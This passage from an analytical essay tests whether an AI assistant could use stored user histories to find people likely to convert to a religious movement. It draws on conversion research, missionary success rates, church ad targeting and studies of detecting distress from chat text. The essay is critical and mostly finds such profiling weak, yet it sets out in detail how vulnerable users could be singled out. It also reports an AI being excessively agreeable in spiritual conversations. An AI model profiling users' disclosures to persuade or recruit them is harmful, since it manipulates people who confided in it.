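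The study is also a poor test of turning points. Up to three years passed between the first survey and a conversion, so somebody could have lost a job, moved to another city and joined a church, all after answering the first survey. Hui and colleagues write that the two groups had not differed in major life events at the start, but they describe no measure of these. They also did not measure felt tension, since their questionnaire covered only symptoms.

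The belief that only one religion is true did predict conversion strongly. The odds of converting were about 19 times as high for non-Christians who held it as for those who didn't, with symptoms, other beliefs and religious friends held constant. This belief isn't one of the three personal conditions, though it may be related to seekership, because someone who has no religion but thinks that exactly one is true has a reason to wonder which one it is.

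Hui and colleagues also cite a 1997 study by Lee Kirkpatrick that followed people for four years. He reported that women who were anxious in close relationships were more likely to convert during that time than women who felt secure or kept their distance. He found no such difference among men. Like the Hong Kong result, this suggests that lasting unease makes conversion somewhat more likely for some people.

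### Necessary conditions and useful signs

Snow and Phillips tested whether each condition was necessary, as the 1965 model seems to claim. A condition that many converts lack can't be necessary, so their 22% refutes the claim for seekership if the figure is roughly right. For profiling, a turning point would be worth looking for as long as people at one converted more often than others did, even if many converts had never had one. Doctors likewise take a cough seriously as a sign of pneumonia, although some patients with pneumonia don't cough.

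The likelihood ratio measures how useful a sign is by comparing how common it is among people who later convert with how common it is among people who do not. Snow and Phillips report a turning point for 72% of converts but give no figure for people who did not convert. If 40% of comparable people who did not convert had also had a turning point, the ratio would be 72 divided by 40, or 1.8. If only 10% had, it would be 7.2.

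Suppose 100 of 1,000 people will convert, which is close to the 10% in the Hong Kong study. At 72%, 72 of the converts are at a turning point. If 40% of the other 900 people are too, a recruiter who approaches everyone at a turning point will talk to 72 converts and 360 others. One in six of the people approached will convert, compared with one in ten for a recruiter who picks people at random.

| Comparable people at a turning point | Likelihood ratio | Share of people at a turning point who convert |
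|---|---|---|
| 72% | 1.0 | 10% |
| 40% | 1.8 | 17% |
| 10% | 7.2 | 44% |

Most movements convert far fewer than one person in ten. If one person in 10,000 would convert, a ratio of 1.8 raises the chance to about one in 5,600, and a ratio of 7.2 raises it to about one in 1,400. Nearly everyone would still say no, but the recruiter would gain more converts per approach, which is the only claim in the profiling argument.

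The true ratio for turning points is probably nearer the bottom of this range. Most of the testimonies date from the years of the Vietnam draft, when many young Americans were leaving school, changing jobs or going into the army, so the comparison group should be young people from those years rather than Americans in general. The 72% may also be too high. If the lowest figure of 47% is right and 40% of comparable people had a turning point, the ratio is about 1.2. Zinnbauer and Pargament's study of students also suggests a low ratio, since converts reported about as many recent life experiences as the other students, although the questionnaire was not designed to find commitments that had ended.

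For tension, the Hong Kong study allows a rough estimate from answers that people gave before they converted. Future converts scored higher on anxiety than non-converts by a little under 0.4 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread. If both groups' scores followed a bell curve of the same width, about a third of future converts would exceed the anxiety level that a fifth of non-converts exceeded, a ratio of about 1.6. This estimate relies on a single result that might be chance and uses anxiety as a stand-in for felt tension, but it gives an idea of how modest the advantage could be.

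Seekership might be a better sign than either, even though fewer converts had it. If 22% of converts had been seekers and only 5% of comparable people were (the 5% is invented for this example), the ratio would be 4.4. A recruiter who approached only seekers would miss more than three-quarters of the possible converts. That would seriously hamper a movement trying to convert America, but it doesn't affect a claim about success per approach. Nobody can work out the real ratio from converts' testimonies alone.

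Multiplying the three ratios together, which gives nearly 13 with the figures used here, would be right only if the conditions occurred independently of each other. In the 1965 account they don't, because tension starts people searching. Someone who has just lost a job is also more likely to be anxious, so learning of the anxiety adds less once the job loss is known.

A high ratio can still mislead a recruiter if it comes from how people meet a group. Seekers go to more meetings and read more pamphlets, so they would convert more often than other people even if they were no easier to persuade. Greil and Rudy give this kind of explanation for why seekership matters more in isolated groups. An AI assistant already talks to its users, whether or not they are seekers, so it would gain little by picking out the seekers if seeking only helps people find a group.

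Premise 1 therefore needs evidence about people who have all heard the message. Galanter's study of guests comes closest. Those who joined and those who left late differed most clearly in their ties to other people. According to Greil and Rudy, Eileen Barker's 1981 comparison found several differences in thinking and emotion between people who joined the Unification Church and people who attended a workshop without joining. These studies give some support to the idea that people's existing traits and circumstances affect how they respond to the message, but neither isolates the effect of felt tension, seekership or a turning point.

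## How human recruiters found their converts

Some human recruiters depended on chance meetings, but others relied on friends and relatives or looked for the kind of person who might join. Premise 2 therefore describes only some recruiters. It holds that they could seldom see the three personal conditions in advance and depended on chance meetings, so they had nothing better to go on than weak signs of who might convert. Even a weak sign is useful to a recruiter in that position.

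### Chance meetings

The best support for the premise is Lofland and Stark's remark that the group's advantage was simply being on the scene. Bertha moved to Elm Knoll in April 1959, and Miss Lee arrived in the nearby university town the same year. Bertha was the first person there to adopt Miss Lee's views, and the other early converts came through friendships that led back to Bertha. If Bertha had moved somewhere else, the group might have started with different people, or not at all.

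Luck of this kind has sometimes brought in converts on a much larger scale. *The Basis of Mormon Success* (Stark, 1998) describes the first Mormon mission to Britain, which set out in 1837 after Joseph Smith, the church's founder, said God had told him to send it. The missionaries landed in Liverpool and went on to Preston, a fast-growing mill town, where they had baptised several hundred people by the end of the year. By 1850 Britain had 30,747 Mormons, more than half of the world's total.

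Stark attributes this partly to social upheaval. Millions of people had left the countryside for crowded industrial cities, and many of them resented the established churches. Many had presumably reached a turning point, so the missionaries could hardly avoid meeting such people and didn't need to identify them first. But the church also chartered ships to America and later lent emigrants money for the journey, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth came from upheaval and how much from the hope of a farm in Utah.

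Recruiters who relied on chance usually did far worse. The sociologist Sean Everton writes that Miss Lee's early public talks won no converts. His blog post *Why Do Some Churches (and Synagogues, Temples, Mosques) Grow?* (2013) also quotes Stark's recollection that the group "had never succeeded in attracting a stranger" when Stark and Lofland began watching it.

Door-to-door evangelism is hardly more productive. A dedicated Jehovah's Witness has about a 95% chance of converting nobody in a given year, according to research by Laurence Iannaccone and Rodney Stark that another sociologist summarised in *Long-shot door-to-door evangelism* (2009). Mormon missionaries do somewhat better, each making four to seven converts a year from thousands of contacts, according to an estimate in The Perfect Response's *What We Can Learn From the Persuasion of LDS Missionaries*. One former missionary, Jonathan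 Hoy, probably talked to nearly 10,000 people during 22 months in Ohio and Greece, and remembers fewer converts than that estimate suggests.

### Friends and relatives

In most movements that sociologists have studied, people joined through someone they already knew. Among the 330 Nichiren Shoshu converts in Snow and Phillips's sample, friends had recruited 58%, relatives 24%, and strangers the remaining 18%. In the local cell that Snow attended, strangers had recruited only two of the 15 most active members.

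David Snow and two colleagues also collected figures from nine earlier studies, and Everton reproduces their table. In three studies of Soka Gakkai, the Japanese movement from which Nichiren Shoshu of America came, friends and relatives accounted for more than 90% of recruits. The share was 79% in a Pentecostal group and 59% among Catholic Pentecostals. Hare Krishna was the main exception, with only 3% of the 63 members studied having joined through people they knew.

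According to Everton, Hare Krishna required members to cut their ties with outsiders, so they had no outside friends left to recruit and had to approach people in public places. Any movement whose converts have weak outside ties, as the 1965 model requires, faces a similar problem. People with few friends may be easier to convert, but they bring in few others.

Recruitment through friends is common but not universal. Lewis (2014), in *Social Networks and Conversion*, examined several new religions and found that friends and relatives were not always the main way converts first met the group. He also found that a movement's methods change as it develops. Everton, in *Networks and Religion*, cites a 2007 study that found that illegal house churches in China recruited many members from outside their networks, but later research found that 90% of rural Chinese Christians had first encountered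 Christianity through someone they knew.

A high share of recruits doesn't necessarily mean a high success rate. If Nichiren Shoshu members had approached friends and relatives as often as strangers, their 82% would mean that people they knew were between four and five times as likely to join. But members also went on recruiting trips to public places. If they approached ten strangers for every friend or relative, people they knew were about 46 times as likely to join. If they approached people they knew five times as often as strangers, the two groups were about equally likely to join.

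Mormon church records allow a more direct comparison. Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge obtained data on all the church's missionaries in Washington State for 1976 and 1977, and published the success rates in 1980. Everton reproduces these rates too.

| How the missionaries met the person | Contacts that led to the person joining |
|---|---|
| Door-to-door visit | 0.1% |
| A member suggested the person, and the missionaries did not give the member's name | 7% |
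| A member suggested the person, and the missionaries gave the member's name | 8% |
| A member set up an appointment | 34% |
| The meeting took place in the home of a Mormon friend or relative | 50% |

A meeting in a friend's home was 500 times as likely to succeed as a visit to a stranger's door. Much of that difference must come from who attended. Someone invited to meet missionaries at a friend's house usually has some idea what the evening will involve, and can decline if they have no interest in religion. Stark points out that missionaries often become involved only after friends or relatives have made the person seriously interested.

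The 50% is also a rate per missionary meeting, not per friend. An article in the church's official magazine advised members to build close friendships with non-Mormons well before bringing up religion. Many of those friendships presumably never led to a meeting, and the table leaves them out. If only one friend in ten agreed to meet the missionaries, and half of those joined, the success rate per friend would be 5%.

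Joining also did not necessarily mean converting in Lofland and Stark's sense. Stark argues that Mormonism appeals to Christians partly because they can keep the Bible and add another scripture to it, while a Christian who joins Hare Krishna has to replace the Bible with the Bhagavad Gita. Some of the new Mormons in Washington State may have changed their worldview only a little.

The two rates for referrals are the most relevant to premise 2. When missionaries contacted people a member had suggested, without naming the member, 7% joined. Naming the member raised this to only 8%, so most of the seventyfold advantage over door-to-door visits probably came from whom members chose to suggest and anything they had already told those people about the church.

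Suppose a missionary knew which householders were at a turning point and visited only them. With a likelihood ratio of 1.8, the higher of the previous section's two rough guesses for turning points, the missionary's success rate would rise from 0.1% to about 0.18%. The members must have known something more useful than who was at a turning point. Perhaps they knew that a neighbour had been trying different churches since a divorce, or perhaps the neighbour had asked them what Mormons believe. We can't tell which from Stark and Bainbridge's figures, but the figures do suggest that ordinary members could recognise a good prospect among the people they knew.

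### Looking for likely people

Lofland and Stark mention in a footnote that the group in their 1965 study recruited mainly by attending religious gatherings while posing as seekers. Lester met one young housewife at an Edgar Cayce Foundation retreat, which he was attending to find possible converts. She felt an immediate bond with him, and he took her to the beach and told her that the Messiah was on earth.

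A person who spends a weekend at a retreat about a psychic has probably done some religious searching. By choosing to go to such places, the group's members could find many seekers at once without knowing anything about them individually, so meeting them was only partly luck. The members couldn't tell in advance which people at a retreat had felt tension or had just left a job, but they could find out a good deal by talking to them.

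Shincheonji, a movement Lee Man-hee founded in South Korea in 1984, reportedly studies potential recruits individually. According to a 2021 thesis by Jo Eun-ah of Yonsei University, summarised in Asia Business Daily's *Why Cult Leaders Keep Asking, "Am I Right?"*, members choose a person and gather information about the person's family, personality and interests. The movement then assigns members with matching characteristics to build a relationship with that person. A former member told UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union, that recruiters openly described the people they wanted as, among other things, lonely and searching for faith.

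Shincheonji's methods are controversial, and some of the evidence comes from former members. Christianity Today reports that the group recruits from existing churches and often withholds its name. Human Rights Without Frontiers' more sympathetic *UK Shincheonji Church* acknowledges that members in Britain ran street surveys for some years without identifying their church. It says the British branch now finds new contacts mainly through personal relationships, seminars, social media and publicised Bible classes. Human Rights Without Frontiers' *FoRB Newsletter* (2023) reported that South Korea's Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit over the movement's deceptive evangelism.

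None of these sources gives a success rate for people whom Shincheonji had studied in advance, so it is unclear from them how much the information helps. According to the thesis, members collect most of it after choosing someone. It would therefore help them decide how to approach a person more than whom to approach. The method also takes a lot of labour, since some people have to do the research and others have to befriend the person.

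American churches have tried to automate the search for converts. *Churches look for new members, with help from personal online data*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Fox Business, describes Gloo, a company in Boulder, Colorado, that helps churches aim advertisements at people who may be going through a crisis. Gloo said that more than 30,000 churches had signed up, about a tenth of those in the United States. In its marketing documents, it claimed to have profiles of some 245 million people and to be able to predict who might have a troubled marriage, an addiction, depression or anxiety.

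To find troubled marriages, Gloo bought a list of 30,000 divorced couples and worked out what they had in common. It then identified more than 33 million married Americans whose behaviour looked similar. Because the couples on the list had already divorced, some of the similarities may have been results of divorce rather than early signs of it. Studying converts after they have converted has the same weakness.

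The predictions were also very broad. In a report for Westside Family Church, near Kansas City, Gloo estimated that 25% of marriages within five miles might be close to divorce. Even if that was right, the church didn't know which couples they were. Gloo said it never showed churches people's names or exact locations. The company stopped using mental-health data after the Journal began its investigation, and one of Gloo's largest data suppliers ended their contract.

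It is unclear whether this kind of targeting works. Sam Neves, an official at the headquarters of the Seventh-day Adventist Church, told the Journal that general advertisements had brought his church more responses than advertisements for specific groups. That counts against targeting if both kinds reached similar numbers of people. But if the general advertisements reached many more people, they could have brought in more responses even if each viewer was less likely to respond.

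Gloo's other method doesn't require a hidden profile. People who search online for help with grief or a difficult marriage may see an ad for a page where they can leave their contact details, and a local church then contacts them. City on a Hill, a Baptist church in Texas, heard from more than a dozen people this way. One of them, a woman who had lost a relative to Covid-19, joined the church's grief support group and then decided to attend a Sunday service.

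The Christian broadcaster CBN reported that Gloo had connected 150,000 people with churches in two years, and that 6,300 churches had registered to receive such enquiries. If the enquiries were shared equally, each church heard from about one person a month. That is not many, but these people had asked to be contacted, which door-to-door missionaries can't assume about the people they visit.

Churches also use the targeting tools that social media companies sell to any advertiser. New America's *God's Conversion Rate* reports that they target people who have just moved to a city or have shown interest in Christian or spiritual material online. These are very rough signs that someone is at a turning point or is a seeker. The churches are usually content to gain members who were already Christians, so we could learn little about conversion from their results even if they published them.

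### Losses after the first contact

Recruiters who found a likely person still had to persuade them to join. The British sociologist Eileen Barker studied the Unification Church by following more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend one of its residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Ninety percent of them did not join, although Barker recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011) that newspapers and anxious parents believed such workshops could brainwash almost anyone. About 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later.

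Barker notes that these results were remarkably similar to those of Marc Galanter's American study, in which 9% of the workshop guests joined. Both rates are far higher than a door-to-door missionary's, but both studies counted only people who had already accepted an invitation to a workshop. If one person in 20 accepted (an invented figure), the 4% who remained after two years would be one in 500 of those the church had invited.

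The recruiters at the London workshops had time to get to know their guests, and still lost nine out of ten. Knowing beforehand which guests would stay could have saved them work. Galanter's joiners differed from the guests who left late in having weaker ties outside the group, but a list of people who were unhappy, searching or newly unemployed would not have shown the recruiters who had a close family at home.

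### What recruiters lacked

Cumorah's *The Law of the Harvest* cites estimates by the Mormon church's missionary department that finding people to teach makes up at least two-thirds of missionary work. It also quotes a church leader, Dallin Oaks, as saying that the average missionary in North America spends only nine hours a week teaching. At the conversion rates reported for Washington State, a missionary would need about 1,000 door-to-door contacts to gain one convert, but only about 14 contacts suggested by church members. Not knowing whom to approach seriously limited these missionaries, and good profiles of strangers could have saved them months of knocking on doors.

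In the group that Lofland and Stark studied, members did more of their work after a promising person had appeared. Miss Lee persuaded Bertha, Minnie Mae, Alice, Merwin and Elmer that her message was true, but they committed their lives to it only many months later, after she had moved into Alice and Merwin's house and could see them every day. When a German immigrant's older sister came to take the doctrine seriously, members spent about 11 months persuading her to leave her flat and live with them. Knowing more about her beforehand might have helped them choose their arguments, but they would still have had to persuade her.

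Nichiren Shoshu needed less from its members, but Snow and Phillips still describe heavy work for each newcomer. The recruiter usually became responsible for the new member, answering questions, making home visits to help with the chanting, introducing the newcomer to others and encouraging attendance at meetings held four evenings a week. The movement warned that a new member who lost touch with the recruiter would probably drift away. A recruiter with a job and a family could have done this for only a few people at a time, even with a perfect list of seekers. An AI would be less limited, since each extra conversation takes few resources.

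Members who recruited their friends already knew a great deal about them, often including whether someone had lost a job or had been unhappy for years. But they knew this only about their own circle, so they could not identify a seeker who had no friends in the movement. Missionaries could reach that person, but only by knocking on hundreds of other doors first.

Premise 2 is therefore true of recruiters who approach strangers on doorsteps and in the street, but much less true of members who approach people they know. These members brought in the majority of recruits in most of the movements studied. Whether an AI would convert more people per contact than human recruiters did depends heavily on which kind of recruiter it is compared with. If a user history made a door-to-door missionary ten times as successful, the success rate would rise from one approach in 1,000 to one in 100. That is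 still lower than the rate in Washington State when a Mormon simply passed on the name of somebody who might be interested, which was about one contact in 14.

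## What a stored user history can show

Church members who suggested a neighbour to the Mormon missionaries presumably knew something about that neighbour's life. Premise 3 is that a user history gives an AI similar knowledge of strangers by showing who has felt tension, is a seeker or is at a turning point. These conditions leave different traces. For example, a lost job is easier to find in a record than a long disappointment.

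### A record with dates

Saved conversations have a clear advantage over the testimonies that Snow and Phillips collected, whose writers had learned to retell their lives in the movement's terms. The conversations are dated, and a user who converts in June can delete one from March but can't rewrite it to sound unhappier. If someone complained of an empty life for two years before hearing of a movement, the movement's doctrine can't have produced the complaint.

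The profiles that assistants compile from conversations are weaker evidence. A profile's statement that someone is unhappy at work is an interpretation, which the software may later replace. Like a convert's account of their own past, such a profile is a retold biography, but software wrote it.

### Recognising tension

Most research on recognising distress from text deals with depression, because a short questionnaire can measure it. The Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) covers symptoms over the past two weeks, and a score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression.

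Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, collected the histories of 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada who had also filled in the questionnaire. Conversations about mental health made up 5.7% of ChatGPT use among the 195 people who scored 10 or more, compared with 3.1% among everyone else.

That difference was too small to identify individuals. Given one person above the threshold and one below it, the researchers' best program would rank them correctly 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The program flagged about half of the people above the threshold. Of everyone it flagged, 34% were above the threshold, compared with 25% of the whole sample. Sehgal and colleagues call this performance insufficient for screening.

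A system described in November did much better. Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, trained a language model on people's first week of conversations with Ash, a mental-health AI. They tested it on 422 other users and found that it would rank a pair of them correctly 88% of the time. At the usual threshold, it flagged 92% of the people who scored 10 or more and wrongly flagged 36% of those who scored lower.

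Some of the improvement probably comes from the method, since the ChatGPT program relied on counting various kinds of words. But the setting must have helped too, because people open Ash to talk about how they feel, whereas most of a ChatGPT history is about something else. About 82% of the Ash users scored 10 or more, so the model had few examples of people who were well. Of the 29 test users with minimal symptoms, it put only one in the right category and rated ten as at least moderately depressed. A general-purpose assistant would have many more users with minimal symptoms.

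If 100 of 1,000 ordinary users scored 10 or more, and the Ash model made errors at the same rates as in its test, it would flag 92 of those 100 and 324 of the other 900. Only 22% of the people it flagged would be depressed. The figure was 91% in the test because most of the people tested were depressed.

Accuracy can also differ between groups. Tieleman and colleagues cite an earlier study of Facebook posts in which a model trained and tested on white participants predicted scores that had a correlation of 0.39 with the actual scores (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was 0.13 among Black participants.

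Depression is only a stand-in for felt tension. Merwin's plans for getting rich had failed for years, but a questionnaire about his past two weeks might not have shown that. A long history could work better because it can show how long a complaint has lasted. Sehgal and colleagues found that people above the threshold had more months in which mental health took up over 5% of their conversations. A model could look for a recurring ambition in the same way, but we can't tell from these results how often it would be right.

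Detection errors also weaken an already weak sign. For anxiety, the Hong Kong study suggested a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. If a model could recognise anxiety as well as the Ash model recognised depression, it would flag about 55% of future converts and 47% of everyone else, reducing the ratio to less than 1.2. With the ChatGPT program's error rates, the ratio would fall to about 1.06, and a recruiter would do little better than by picking people at random.

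### Noticing an event and predicting one

Users tell an assistant about some turning points in their lives, so it doesn't have to infer them. People who want help with a redundancy letter or a divorce have to explain what has happened, so the event enters the record soon after it occurs. Linked email and bank accounts can add events that the user never mentioned.

The record is less informative about whether the event left a gap, because people seldom tell an assistant that nothing has come up. An AI would have to ask the user or guess from what the user hasn't mentioned.

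Predicting an event before it happens is much harder, although people's language sometimes changes beforehand. In *Evidence of an impending breakup may exist in everyday conversation*, Seraj, Pennebaker and Blackburn (2021) studied Reddit users who had gone through a breakup. The users' language had begun to change subtly weeks or months earlier, well before they consciously decided to end the relationship. The researchers found similar but fainter patterns in people going through upheavals unrelated to a relationship.

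The researchers began with people who had broken up, so the finding has the same gap as the studies of converts. It doesn't show how often a person's language changes in this way when a couple has a bad month but stays together.

Studies that try to forecast events for a whole sample are a fairer test, and their results have been poor. In 2017, the Fragile Families Challenge gave researchers data on American families interviewed repeatedly since the birth of a child. The researchers tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that all 160 models they submitted performed poorly. The best were only modestly better than a simple formula with four variables.

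Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, extended the test to 484 outcomes. They had more than 15,000 variables from the first nine years of each child's life and trained up to 15,160 models per outcome. For the median outcome, the chosen models explained about 3% of the variation between people. For 31% of the outcomes, these models did no better than predicting the average for everybody. A model using a single variable usually did almost as well as the full procedure.

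The most predictable outcomes included the child's height, the household's income and whether the parents were married to each other. These tend to persist or change gradually, so the past is a good guide to them. At a turning point, by contrast, a person's commitments change. The models also had to predict outcomes six years ahead, while a recruiter might need to predict only six weeks ahead. We can't tell from the study how much a shorter interval would help.

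Another line of work treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats text as a sequence of words. The model life2vec, described in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), learned from Danish government records covering some six million people. It first learned to fill in missing events and recognise their correct order, and researchers then trained it to predict outcomes such as early death and personality. *ASCENDgpt* (2025), a paper on predicting heart disease, reports life2vec's score for early death as 0.41, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. That is a real improvement on guessing, but it doesn't show how well the model could predict events after which a person might convert.

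*LifeSentence*, a successor from May 2026, predicts ordinary events. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained an existing language model on the lives of about 65,000 people from a German survey, written out as text. Given a life up to some point, the model correctly predicted the type of the next event 61.6% of the time, and both the event and the person's age 35.3% of the time. A standard machine-learning method scored 58.2% and 15.0%, so the language model's main advantage was in timing.

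These scores are better than the family study would suggest, partly because the task is easier. It guarantees that another event is coming, and many events follow one another closely, as the end of military service follows its start. All the models did worse for people aged 20 to 30, the age at which many of the converts in the 1965 study had joined. When the researchers inserted a false event into a person's history, marriages and divorces were the hardest to spot because their timing varies so much from person to person.

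A user history may show what a person intends to do, which most official records don't. Cantrell and colleagues cite research in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large government registry, largely because the survey asked people whether they wanted children. Similarly, someone who means to leave a job may ask an assistant about it months in advance, which tells the AI about a turning point early without it having to forecast anything.

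The profiling argument probably requires only that an AI can detect an event such as a divorce, since an AI that detected it a week late would still have time to act on it.

### What conversations reveal about seekers

Searches and purchases rarely show whether someone is a seeker, a scholar or a curious reader, since all three can search for "Buddhism" or buy the same book. But people often tell an assistant why they are asking.

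Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They read 400 of the conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or reflections. Nearly all of these included a request, usually about what the person had disclosed. One Brazilian user pasted in a verse of scripture and asked what it meant, then described a religious role they were preparing for and how poor health was making it difficult. A search for the verse would not have revealed the role or the health problems.

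People also disclose more as they get used to the assistant. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the expressive share of conversations rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points between users' first three active months and their last three, with increases for 81% of users. The participants were online gig workers who had agreed to sell their histories, so they may have been less guarded than most people or had less to hide.

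Emotional conversations are fairly common. In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 10% of American adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice. The share was about one in five among adults under 30, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

Questions about faith and purpose are rarer. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers a sample of about 639,000 conversations, each from a different user, in March and April. In about 6% of them, the user asked what to do in their own life. Health, careers, relationships and money accounted for 76% of those conversations. Spirituality ranked below all four. Money was the smallest of the four at 11%, so spirituality made up less than 0.7% of the whole sample. This figure misses some seekers because Anthropic excluded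 requests for general information, such as what a religion teaches.

Data on when users raise a subject can easily mislead. Microsoft's report *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorted 37.5 million conversations with its assistant Copilot by subject and found that religion and philosophy moved up the ranking between late night and dawn. It describes this as a time when users ask the big questions. But the report gives only rankings, so these subjects could move up simply because people stop asking about work.

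*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions in which people said they had used chatbots to think about life's purpose, moral dilemmas and spiritual questions. One person described a close friend who had become deeply absorbed in conversations with ChatGPT during intense grief. These descriptive accounts show that people talk to chatbots about grief and purpose, but they don't show how often.

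Many people who ask about religion already have one, so they are not seekers. In a survey by Barna, a polling firm that studies religion, about a third of practising American Christians said they had asked an AI for spiritual guidance or about the Bible in the past month. Barna did the research with Gloo, the company that helps churches find people in difficulty.

*Ansari* (2026) reports that the Islamic assistant of the same name had served more than 140,000 conversations by March. Its developers sorted 10,000 of them by hand into five groups, including understanding Islam, religious practice and preparing sermons or lessons. Only a few conversations were about grief, anxiety or a crisis. A person who asks whether a food is permitted, or who is preparing a sermon, has usually already chosen a religion. An AI that counted every religious question as a sign that the user is a seeker would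 mostly flag committed believers.

An assistant may also encourage the interest it records. Anthropic found that Claude was excessively agreeable in 38% of guidance conversations about spirituality, compared with 9% of all guidance conversations. If a user wonders aloud whether a coincidence was fate and the assistant agrees too readily, an idle remark may turn into a long conversation about destiny. Anyone who reads the history later could mistake that conversation for evidence that the user was on a spiritual search.

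### Silence and role-play

Many important events in a user's life never appear in their stored history. *Inspecting Vulnerability to Depression From Social Media Affect* describes 77 users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, who told researchers they had been through a stressful event. Only about 10% had mentioned it in a post. People probably tell a private assistant more than they post publicly, but the lack of a mention is still weak evidence that something didn't happen. A user who has never mentioned a marriage may be single, happily married, or divorced and unable to bring themselves to write about it.

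Some histories are short. A quarter of the people who gave their data to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had 15 conversations or fewer, and the median was 60. An AI can learn about someone's old ambitions only if they come up in conversation. Company rules also create gaps. Claude's stored notes leave out religious beliefs by default, even when the user has discussed them at length.

What people type can also suggest doubts or troubles that aren't their own. A novelist may spend a month writing as a priest who has lost his faith. A teacher may ask for arguments that life has no purpose to use in class. A woman may describe her brother's divorce as if it were her own because that is quicker. Two people may share an account. A careful model would often recognize these cases from the surrounding text, but not if, for example, the novelist never mentions the novel.

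McKinnon's point that people tell their lives differently in a job application and a divorce petition also applies to a stored user history, even though its dates are right. An assistant may help write both documents, and neither necessarily shows how the person feels.

### Predicting persuasion directly

A recruiter could skip the three conditions and ask a model to predict who will change their mind. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles for Personalized Persuasiveness Prediction* (Park, Park and colleagues, January 2026) tests this kind of prediction with data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a mark called a delta to any comment that changes their view. The task was to predict which comments would earn a delta, using the opinion, the comment and the poster's earlier posts.

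The average history held 784 earlier posts and comments, too many to use at once. The researchers trained one language model to search for relevant items and another to turn them into a short profile, which a third model used to make the prediction. The training rewarded profiles that led to correct predictions.

With the largest openly available model tested, the profile raised the F1 score from 33% to 47%. F1 combines the share of successful comments that the model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. But the model ranked a successful comment above an unsuccessful one only slightly more often, about 68% of the time with the profile and 65% without any history. For GPT-4o mini, the profile slightly reduced this figure. Most of the models' predictive ability came from the opinion and the comment themselves.

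Profiles made only from demographic details did poorly, and other general-purpose summaries sometimes made predictions worse than having no profile. Park and colleagues found no kind of personal information that was useful for every opinion. The three models also disagreed about which parts of a person's history were useful. When each listed the five most useful items for a given post, the lists had little more than one item in common on average.

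This suggests that a user's history may be a poor guide to how persuadable they are. Newer models might do better than the old ones in this study. But the task was also easier than predicting conversion, because everyone in the data had asked for counter-arguments and only had to change their mind about one opinion.

### How many people a profile would flag

The evidence on the separate conditions doesn't show how well a profile combining them would work, so the following figures are invented. Suppose an AI has 1,000,000 users, 100 of whom would convert if it approached them. Its profile flags 80 of those 100 and 10% of everyone else.

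The AI also wrongly flags 10% of the other 999,900 people, or 99,990. Of the 100,070 people it flags in total, 80, or 0.08%, would convert. It misses another 20 who would have converted.

This is still a large success by the profiling argument's measure. Approaching everybody takes 10,000 contacts per convert, while approaching only the flagged users takes about 1,250, or one-eighth as many.

As the table shows, the result depends mainly on how many users the profile flags who would not convert. The weak profile has roughly the error rates of the program that looked for depression in ChatGPT histories. The strict profile is hypothetical and flags only 1% of the people who would not convert.

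| Profile | Future converts flagged | Other users flagged | Contacts per convert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (everyone approached) | 100 | 999,900 | 10,000 |
| Weak | 49 | about 320,000 | about 6,500 |
| Main example | 80 | 99,990 | about 1,250 |
| Strict | 80 | 9,999 | about 126 |

The main example is probably optimistic. It implies a likelihood ratio of 8, well above the rough estimates for tension and turning points, and detection errors would lower those estimates further. To reach 8, the profile would have to depend heavily on seekership, for which there is no good estimate.

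### What a contact costs

If a profile reduced the number of contacts a missionary needs per convert from 10,000 to 1,250, and each doorstep conversation took ten minutes, the missionary would need about 210 hours per convert instead of nearly 1,700. One person could then make about eight times as many converts in a year.

An AI saves much less. If each contact costs one cent in computing, the cost per convert falls from $100 to about $12.50. The AI also loses the 20 converts the profile missed. Approaching the remaining users would bring in those 20 for about $9,000, or $450 each. A movement whose converts hand over their wages would gladly pay that, so judged only by the cost of contact, it would do better to approach everyone.

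Profiling users can take more computation than the contact it saves. Park and colleagues' method processed about 3,400 tokens for each prediction, and methods that summarised a person's whole history needed between 21,000 and 43,000. A hundred-word message takes perhaps 150. An outside group would have to build the profiles from scratch, but an assistant that already keeps them for other reasons would avoid much of this computation.

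So profiling helps most when each contact takes a lot of effort, which is not true for an AI. This doesn't refute the profiling argument, but an AI's operator might have little reason to care about converts per contact. That rate would matter more if each convert needed months of conversation, or if the AI handed promising people over to human members with limited time.

Unwanted contacts can also lead to public complaints. If one person in 1,000 complains publicly after being approached, an AI that contacts everybody draws ten complaints for each convert, while one that uses the profile draws between one and two. Limiting complaints could be a better reason for an AI's operator to use a profile than saving money on messages.

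A complaint about profiling is likely to do more harm than a complaint about spam. People who realize that an assistant approached them because of something they had told it about their divorce lose more than the few minutes spam wastes. The public is already uneasy. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), Americans said on balance that chatbots hurt the people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress more than they help. According to Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026), nearly half of practising Christians would trust AI with their spiritual growth, but 72% worry about it replacing pastors or other spiritual leaders.

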